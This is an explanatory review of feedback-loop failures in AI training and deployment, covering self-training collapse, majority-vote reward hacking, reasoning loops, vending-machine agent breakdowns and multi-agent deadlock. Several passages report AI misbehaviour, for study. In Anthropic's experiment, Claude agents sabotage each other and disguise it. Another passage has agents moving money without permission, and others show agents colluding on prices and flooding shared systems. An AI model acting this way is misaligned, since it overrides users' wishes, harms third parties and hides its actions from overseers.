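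Liu and Han tested the two conditions separately. They had StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, continue passages from Wikipedia, and retrained it on its continuations for three generations. The table gives the percentage of four-word sequences in the final texts that were unique.

| | Same seeds in every generation | New seeds in every generation |
|---|---|---|
| **One seed for all texts** | 15.2% | 95.5% |
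| **A separate seed for each text** | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The rapid loss required both conditions. Using a separate seed for each text prevents it and requires no extra resources, but doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the repetitive text. When Liu and Han used separate seeds with the damaged model, 82 per cent of its four-word sequences were unique, but one phrase still appeared in 46 per cent of the texts.

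Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, although they rarely repeated themselves. In one of them, 93 per cent of the texts contained long runs of symbols, which scored as highly diverse on the count of four-word sequences.

Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in published data from an experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model. In one round, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that one batch with a shared seed would produce. They did not establish how much this affected that experiment's conclusions, or whether it explains other reports of rapid collapse. They ran most of their own settings only once, and the rapid loss did not occur when sampling was less random.

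### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known solution. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without known solutions. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if it agreed with the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

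Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can work because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of ten questions, and picks the right one 60 per cent of the time on seven questions and 40 per cent on the other three. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 per cent. If training makes it always give its more likely answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent. It then gets the other three questions wrong every time, but still receives the full reward on them because all its attempts agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this kind of reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer toward 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

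The example explains the rise and why it has a ceiling, but not a later fall. The fall is possible because the same weights produce the answers to all questions. When the model tries to solve a hard problem, its attempts give many different answers, and few of them earn a reward. If it instead gives the same stock answer every time, whatever the question, its answers all match and earn the maximum reward on every problem.

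Shafayat and colleagues observed both phases. On three sets of unseen competition problems, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the peak of a model trained on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, it reached 75 per cent of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, then deteriorated after 400 to 600 training steps. As its accuracy collapsed, its reward suddenly rose, and the model now wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

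In other experiments, how well the method worked depended on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under prolonged training with majority voting. When the reward was the model's own confidence instead, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tests a remedy that doesn't need known answers, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer to a rephrased version of the same question. Accuracy stayed stable in three models with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. A model that gave the same stock answer to both versions would still earn full reward, so rephrasing seems to make this failure harder to reach but not impossible.

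As of October 2026, researchers had not settled when training a model on its own output or judgement works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). They also disagreed about what causes the gains. Some studies trace improvements in mathematics to rewards unrelated to correctness, or to test problems already in the model's training data. In those cases, higher accuracy would not show that the model had learned from its own verdicts.

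### Falling entropy

Models can lose variety even when the reward is based on correct answers. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p·ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if one token is certain and ln 2, or 0.69, if two are equally likely. The quantity eᴴ can be read as the effective number of options, which is 2 in the second case.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models from several families on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. Entropy fell steeply early on, and performance R on unseen tasks rose along a curve that they could fit with two constants:

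R = b − a·eᴴ

For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, performance is 43 per cent at H = 1 and 54 per cent at H = 0.5. It can't exceed 60 per cent, the value at H = 0, because the model then no longer produces alternatives to compare. In the experiments, more than 90 per cent of both the improvement and the loss of entropy occurred in the first third of training.

Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also earn above-average rewards, because training then makes them even more likely. Cui and colleagues restricted updates for the small fraction of tokens where this effect was strongest. Entropy then stayed higher and the models performed better, so the fitted curve describes training without such measures and isn't a general limit.

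Shafayat and colleagues observed a different failure from falling entropy. The final answers became uniform, but the text before them was so random that its entropy was very high. A monitor that raised an alarm only when average entropy was low would have missed it.

Checkable rewards do not guarantee stability either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,250 papers, describes an experiment in which tests determined whether a model's programs worked. The share of working programs rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

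### Playing against copies

A program that learns a game by playing against itself needs no human examples, and the rules of the game determine the winner. KataGo, an open-source program trained this way, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring around some of the adversary's stones and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the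 strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

KataGo had played millions of games, but always against opponents with the same weakness. Neither side tried to surround such a ring, so KataGo did not learn to defend one. This failure occurred because certain positions hardly ever arose. Self-play can also fail in a different way, by cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors.

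*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first by adding positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng's team trained a defender against a series of new attackers for nine rounds. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the encircling strategy.

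These failures occurred even though the rules of Go determine the winner of every game without error. A reliable check corrects only the mistakes that come up in training, so the loop also needs opponents that look for new ones.

### How much outside checking is enough

Chen and colleagues distinguish four ways in which self-improvement loops fail.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
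| Self-confirmation | The model and its judge share errors, so confident mistakes earn rewards | Majority voting |
| Collapse | Successive models lose parts of the original data | Stories that replace earlier stories |
| Loss of diversity | The loop settles on a narrow range of tasks | A model that sets its own problems and keeps to the kind that earns rewards |
| Fixed framing | The loop pursues a goal that is no longer the right one | A research agent that finds the right answer but defends an explanation its data contradict |

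They argue that the first three can be detected from inside the loop because they change quantities it already tracks, but that fixed framing cannot, because the loop evaluates everything against the goal it was given. The experiments above suggest that detection is harder than this. The number of bags stayed normal while typical bags disappeared, and incoherent text scored as diverse. In each case, researchers noticed the problem only because they also measured something else.

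Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by reliability, with formal proof checkers first, followed by tests that run a program, trained judges, and finally the model's own confidence or consistency. They find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the strongest checks exist, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. A signal from outside the model doesn't necessarily check correctness. User approval, for example, contributed to a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

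According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs, and the experiments do not give a single figure. A tenth of the original text was enough to prevent most of the damage in OPT-125m, but a mix with 56 per cent real images was often not enough to preserve typical bags.

A theoretical result in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the amount varies. Amin and colleagues consider a classifier that retrains on a growing pool of examples. The previous model supplies a share α of the new labels, and the rest are correct. The usual method chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. If α is 60 per cent, then wherever the old model is wrong, about 60 of every 100 new labels repeat its mistake. The new model may therefore keep the mistake, and they prove that learning can stall this way once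 α exceeds one half.

The same labels still contain enough information to find the mistake. Where the old model is right, all the new labels agree with it, so if 40 labels out of 100 disagree, that is a sign of error. Amin and colleagues construct methods that eventually learn the correct classifier whatever the share of model-made labels, as long as some labels are correct and computing time is unlimited. The amount of outside data a loop needs therefore depends on how the loop uses that data.

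Even a small amount of checking can help if it comes at the right point. Chen and colleagues describe a run-time loop in which models criticised their own answers for ten rounds and changed them less and less. A single outside check in the third round got the models revising again. The paper also describes an automated system that spent several weeks improving the training of a 30-billion-weight model. When its internal score reached record highs while an external score did not improve, the system began to treat such gains as a warning.

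### From small models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used language models with between 9 million and 7 billion weights, or image generators with tiny training sets. The largest AI developers train much bigger models on trillions of words, filtered and drawn from many sources. The number of generations or training steps before a small model fails is therefore weak evidence of when a frontier model would fail.

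Making a model larger does not by itself prevent these failures. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse. Some causes are also unrelated to size. In a model of any size, a reward for agreement does not depend on whether the answer is true, and a shared seed gives every text in a batch the same random numbers. A larger model might find a stock answer sooner or later than a small one, but the answer would earn the same reward.

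Full replacement of the data is the least realistic part of the early experiments. The loss of rare content is more relevant, because it can occur while real data keep arriving and average scores look good. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is happening in frontier models because, as Chen and colleagues note, they can see only what the leading laboratories choose to publish about their own training loops.

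## Experiments with single models and robots that repeat themselves or stall

A system can get stuck in a loop at run time, without any retraining, because an early mistake stays in its input and can keep recurring. The easiest case to observe is a language model that repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit.

### Reasoning models that repeat the same text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine such models 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Each model attempted every problem 20 times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. The researchers counted an answer as a loop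 if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A looser threshold of 10 tokens and 10 repetitions mostly added false alarms, such as harmless reuse of a formula.

| Model | Weights | Answers that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
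| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models are students that learned from reasoning written by the larger QwQ. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause. The smallest student looped more on harder problems, with loops in 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest and 13 per cent at the easiest. Two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to present it.

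In one problem about pairs of letters, the smallest student kept restating that the two letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. Another model checked the continuations for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. It found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's, so it was still possible to make progress from that point.

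### Why the easy step wins

Suppose a chain of reasoning reaches a point where the right next step is one of n hard steps, depending on the problem, and all n are equally common in the training data. The right step follows with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the next step is an easy one that leads back to an earlier point, such as restating a known fact. Pipis and colleagues prove that if a student cannot tell the n situations apart, the best fit to the data gives the easy step probability p and each hard step probability (1 − p)/n.

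With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the probability of the right step drops from 0.7 to 0.7/5 = 0.14, while that of the easy step, going back, stays at 0.3. At temperature zero the most probable step is always chosen, so this student always goes back, whereas a perfect learner always makes progress. Three indistinguishable possibilities are enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is less than 0.3.

A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example it has the following effect.

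| Temperature | Student takes the easy step | Student takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

A low temperature makes the perfect learner more reliable but keeps the student stuck in a loop. Raising the temperature stops the repetition without correcting the fault that causes it. Even at T = 1, the student takes the right step on only one visit in seven, and its reasoning is much longer than necessary.

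Pipis and colleagues confirmed this with a small network trained from scratch on walks through a simple graph. Each walk went from a start node to a junction with five paths, only one of which led to the goal, and could return to the start from any node. In one version, the walks also sometimes tried wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the network's walks averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the step limit only 72 per cent of the time.

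A higher temperature can also make answers slightly worse. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), models scored and reviewed stories on 14 criteria, and most failed runs contained a loop. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the loop rate from 14.5 to 4.5 per cent, but agreement with the reference scores fell from 0.497 to 0.482.

Loops can arise even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20 per cent. The trained network was off by only a few percentage points, but its errors persisted from one visit to the next, so at temperature zero it often took the same wrong path repeatedly, and it reached the goal in 44 per cent of cases. Copying of earlier choices does not seem to fully explain this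 persistence, because the network's second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though at temperature zero the network always takes the top-ranked path.

In this version, raising the temperature almost fully fixes the problem because the errors are small. At the higher temperatures tested, the network reached the goal about 99 per cent of the time, and at T = 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. The network also reached the goal every time at temperature zero when the training walks were changed to slightly favour paths they had not yet tried.

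### Loops that tighten

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues added endless loops to their graph network's training data, at a rate of one example in a thousand. Once the network started to loop, its probability of repeating the loop rose toward 1.

Whether the chance of escape falls as the loop repeats matters more than the initial chance. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the loop at every repetition, about one loop in 200 lasts 50 repetitions. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, 81 per cent of loops never end.

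In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) attribute the tightening to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next one. The models they examined attend mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent text. Once the recent text is repetitive, it draws even more attention and makes the same continuation more likely, creating a positive feedback loop.

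They also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that require either long exact arithmetic or tracking many steps. R1-Distill-Qwen, with 7 billion weights, looped on 62 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of AIME problems at the same settings. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, looped on about 5 per cent of LoopBench problems when they reasoned before answering, and on no AIME problems.

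Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. This may be partly because LoopBench counts repeated digits as well as repeated statements. In the Qwen3 family, repeated statements fell from 10 to 4 per cent as models grew from 8 to 32 billion weights, while repeated digits rose from 19 to 26 per cent. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also reports fewer loops in larger models among failed attempts at AIME problems.

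Before a model repeats itself word for word, it often goes round the same few ideas in different words, with many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues used this as an early warning. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity after each sentence i and gives a score xᵢ, which is higher when the activity resembles a loop. A running total then adds up the excess over a reference value r, the average score in normal reasoning:

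Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

With r = 0.5, for example, the scores 0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0 give totals of 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. The total soon falls back after a single high score but keeps rising during a run of them. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight models, this method predicted 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, about 40 sentences ahead on average, and gave false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal answers. The false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 5 per cent of answers looped, and a detector caught 76 per cent of loops but wrongly flagged 28 per cent of normal answers, only one alarm in eight would be correct. An alarm could reasonably trigger a second check that takes little compute, but it would not be enough reason to stop the model.

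### Suppressing the repetition

Another approach is to lower the probability of any token that would repeat earlier text. A widely used rule called DRY increases the penalty with the length of the repeated passage. Certain tokens, such as punctuation marks, restart the count of repeated tokens, so the penalty stays limited in text where they are frequent. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), loops are also most common in such text. Under default settings, one open-weight model looped in 0 per cent of prose answers and 21 per cent of structured ones, such as data files, while another looped in 7 and 16 per cent.

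DRY also lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points. Replacing its length-based penalty with one based on the number of repetitions avoided this loss, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the limit. However, the model produced fewer new items when it wrote lists.

Removing exact repetition can turn a loop into a livelock. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tests small edits to a model's internals that make word-for-word loops rarer. After the edits, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often responded to difficult factual questions by correcting themselves endlessly. One generated thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode, and continued even after writing "I am looping". Counting exact repetitions would not detect this failure, and penalizing repetition cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

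### Loops through the outside world

An agent's output can also return to it through its surroundings. Alexander Pan and colleagues described an early version in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In their simulations, a model repeatedly rewrote a social-media post to attract more engagement. Engagement rose, but the posts also became more toxic, because each round started from an already more provocative version. An agent's policy can drift similarly when it responds to errors. For example, if a payment fails for lack of funds, the agent may move money from another account without permission. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, meaning that a model pursues a stated goal during use and causes harmful side effects. A test that allows only one attempt cannot detect it.

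Other loops begin when an agent misreads an event. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email, and told a second agent when to fill the machine. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

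The failures usually started when the agent tried to have the machine filled on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later that day, so the attempt failed. Checking the stock again the next day would have solved the problem, but the agent concluded that something was seriously wrong, and this conclusion became part of the text it used to choose its next action.

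In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. It kept receiving automatic reminders to continue its mission and replied, in increasingly strange terms, that no business existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The reminders did not help because they contained no new information about the stock. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it reread an old email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to fill the machine.

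Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their memory, the latest 30,000 tokens of the history, had filled up. Across nine models, there was almost no correlation (0.167) between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. A larger memory didn't help GPT-4o mini either, which did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. Nine averages are a small sample, but the results fit the explanation that the content of the memory mattered more than its size. A mistaken belief stays in the recent history if the agent restates it every day.

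These breakdowns are no longer typical of the best models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, as saying the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017 in a second version of the test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as harder, with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where models compete.

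However, an agent can stay coherent and still manage poorly. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year in the second version. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents supply a network of machines, four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule for reordering stock.

An agent can also start a loop that keeps running without its involvement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email, a chat service and files. In response to harmless requests, the agents readily started background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into open-ended ones.

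### Planning instead of acting

Some agents stall because they rely on their own predictions instead of feedback from the computer. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software faults. Some agents kept extending their plans without carrying them out. Others issued a series of dependent commands without waiting for the result of the first, or gave up because they predicted failure.

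A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for this tendency without knowing whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and higher scores were associated with fewer successful fixes.

Difficult faults might cause both long deliberation and failure. An experiment with OpenAI's o1 model partly avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same fault.

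| Method | Faults fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low reasoning effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two attempts at low effort, keep the one with the lower overthinking score | 27.3% | $800 |
| One attempt, high reasoning effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing between the two attempts at random would have fixed only about 21 per cent on average, so the score helps identify the better attempt. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since a model may also deliberate more when an attempt is already going badly. The high-effort result also shows that more reasoning can help overall, even if some of it is wasted.

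### Robots on a grid

The same kinds of failure are easier to follow step by step in robots that plan routes on a map. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) catalogues 14 of them, which he calls neuroses, and proposes a way to detect and end each one. The neuroses fall into four broad groups.

| Behaviour | Howard's names | Sign of trouble | Escape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between nearly equal plans | Flip-flop, plan churn, tie-break thrash, corridor thrashing, optimality compulsion | The plan keeps changing for negligible gains | Carry out several steps before replanning, and switch only for a clear gain |
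| Standing still or staying in known territory | Paralysis, hypervigilance, exploration paralysis | Much planning, little or no progress | Limit the pauses, make waiting steadily more costly, and reward exploration |
| Moving without getting closer | Perseveration loop, futile search, myopic ping-pong | The robot revisits cells or keeps reversing | Penalise reversals and repeat visits, and require some progress |
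| Conflicting or mistaken estimates | Belief incoherence, policy oscillation, metric mismatch | Two planners disagree, priorities drift, or real costs exceed forecasts | Weigh the planners by confidence, smooth the priorities, and correct the forecasts |

Most of the escape rules are forms of hysteresis, and Howard lets the robot override them if it encounters danger, finds a much better plan or receives new information.

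The perseveration loop needs only two cells. Suppose the robot must move at every step and always chooses the neighbouring cell with the lowest fear value. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours are cell B at 0.3 and two cells at 0.9. Cell B's neighbours are A and two cells at 0.4. The robot moves from A to B because 0.3 is less than 0.9, then returns to A because 0.1 is less than 0.4, and it repeats these two moves forever. It follows the rule correctly each time, but the rule ignores where it has just been.

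A penalty for undoing the previous move ends the loop if it is greater than 0.3, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1. A penalty of 0.4 raises the score for going back from B to A to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the robot moves on to one of the cells at 0.4. A penalty of 0.2 raises it only to 0.3, so the loop continues.

Howard also suggests forbidding immediate reversals, which works whatever the values are. But under that rule, a robot that started at B and moved to A would have to enter a cell at 0.9, whereas the penalty of 0.4 would let it return to B and leave through a cell at 0.4. Neither rule prevents cycles through three or more cells, because these contain no immediate reversal. To prevent these longer cycles, Howard adds a penalty that grows each time the robot revisits a cell.

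These remedies are mostly proposals. The only simulations that Howard reports concern learned avoidance, which he calls a phobia. A robot looks for food on a 10-by-10 grid. It can see all the food and every obstacle, but not which food is poisonous. After eating poisonous food, it stores an aversive memory that raises the penalty on the cells involved. In one run, the robot took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. In another, it went to food five moves away instead of food four moves away.

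The second choice follows from the robot's costs. Its route had a total cost of 7.76, made up of 5 for the moves and 2.76 for bad memories along the way. The shorter route took only 4 moves but had stronger memories. If those carried the same weight, they would have added about 4.04, for a total of 8.04. Seeing the whole map does not change these totals, because the map shows the robot where the food and obstacles are, while the extra cost comes from its memory.

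The robot may also keep avoiding a cell after the danger is gone. Once the robot eats a piece of food, the simulation removes it and places a new piece elsewhere, so the poison that caused the memory is no longer there. A robot that avoids the cell does not find this out, just as police learn nothing about crime in an area they never patrol. Unless the memory fades by itself, something has to send the robot back, so Howard calls for deliberately retesting options that the robot has learned to avoid.

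Detectors for dithering or standing still would not detect the problem, because the robot moves steadily toward its goal. Howard therefore proposes a search program that evolves maps to provoke the robot's worst behaviour, much as the adversary programs searched for weaknesses in KataGo. He reports no results from this program.

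## Experiments with agents that share resources or have incompatible tasks

Agents that share a queue, a program or a narrow aisle can get stuck together even if each acts sensibly. In the experiments below, researchers changed either the agents or the rules they work under.

### Language models at the dining table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of one model share a table, and each is shown only its own meals and the two forks beside it. A game lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, a copy grabs the left or right fork, puts down what it holds, or waits. If two copies reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy gets it. A copy that holds both forks at the end of a step eats and releases them automatically. The standard prompt defines deadlock and includes an instruction to avoid it, but no method for doing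 so.

A game counts as deadlocked as soon as the philosophers hold all five forks and nobody has two. This definition is broader than the usual one, because a philosopher could still put a fork down.

| Player | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns | Games per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 20 |
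| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 30 |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% | 30 |

Random moves did best when all acted at once. On the first step, a deadlock requires all five to grab the fork on the same side. If each independently grabs the left fork with probability q and the right fork otherwise, the chance of this is

q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵

If each of the five agents independently chooses a given side with probability q, the chance that all five choose the same side is 6 per cent for q = 0.5, 59 per cent for q = 0.9 and 77 per cent for q = 0.95. A preference for one side is harmless in a single agent but dangerous when all five share it.

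The samples are small. The 25 per cent for GPT-5.2 is five games out of 20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 47 per cent, which overlaps the interval for random moves. The ranking of the other four models is also mostly uncertain.

The paper also counts running out of time as a deadlock, which explains the odd results for Claude and Grok when they took turns. In its deadlocked games, Claude chose to wait in about 36 per cent of its moves, and the game ended with nobody holding two forks and nobody letting go. However, the paper does not seem to apply this rule consistently. Under its definition, time has run out if some philosopher has not eaten a target number of meals. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.115 meals per step in the turn-taking games, or about 3.5 in 30 steps, which is too few for all five philosophers to have eaten. Yet none of these games counts as a deadlock.

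Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest rate, with all philosophers acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
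| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers and ten forks | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails because all the philosophers write at the same time. They can all announce the same plan, and nobody can react before moving. With three rounds they can answer each other, and they did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. The extra rounds require four to five times as many calls to the model.

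Under the ordering rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Like numbering the forks, this prevents a circular wait. But some neighbours compete for the same first fork, and the lower-numbered one always wins ties, so the same philosophers lose every time. If all five are always hungry and follow the rule exactly, two of them never eat. The rule produced more meals than any other change at the five-seat table, but also the lowest fairness score in the study.

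Deadlock is less likely at a larger table because more philosophers have to make the same choice. If each grabs the left fork with probability 0.8, the chance that all grab on the same side is 33 per cent with five philosophers and 11 per cent with ten. Copies that always chose alike would deadlock at a table of any size, as in Lehmann and Rabin's proof. The fall to 10 per cent therefore indicates that Gemini's choices varied from seat to seat.

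Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. Their results show that the protocol can determine it, at least for Gemini. Most of the changes were tested in only 20 games each, and zero deadlocks in 20 games is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. The model also matters, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini had clearly different deadlock rates under the same standard rules.

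### Three agents with one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which the agents' tasks could not all succeed, unlike the dining philosophers problem, where everyone can eat if they coordinate. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate the same Python program on a shared server, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

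All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they turned to sabotage. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised what they had done. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one refuse to go on.
- **Truce:** all agree to a solution, such as standing down.
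- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, the newest of the larger models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. An unsettled run is a livelock, in which the agents keep replacing one another's work. Force ends the livelock by breaking the symmetry between the agents, in favour of the first agent to lock the others out.

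The 98 per cent figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. The runs counted as truces for Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, include some in which one agent first took control by force and later gave it back.

A truce does not always serve the users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three versions and keep the winner. The Rust agent had proposed this partly because it expected Rust to win, and the other two then gave up their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. In other truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a human to step in. This was better, because the agents' instructions gave them no way to decide which language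 the program should end up in.

The experiment shows how such a conflict may develop, but not how often one arises. Anthropic deliberately assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the server, although it says behaviour in real use inspired the test. All the agents were also copies of one model, and copies may agree with each other more easily than models from different companies would.

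### The same choice many times over

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no means of coordinating. They started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents can flood a shared system with requests without any ill will. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second to a system that has limited places and picks among the requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second instead, it gets 30 out of every 39 places, or 77 per cent. Once all ten do the same, each is back to a tenth, but the system has 30 times the traffic to handle. An agent that then goes back to one request a second on its own loses nearly all its places.

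Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. Limits built into the system do not need the agents' consent. *HiveMind* (2026) compares the problem to scheduling processes in an operating system, which restricts how many processes run at once and how much of the system's resources each may use.

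Agents built on the same model also make the same choices when no resource is scarce. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time. This similarity also let agents in a pricing test match each other's prices without exchanging messages.

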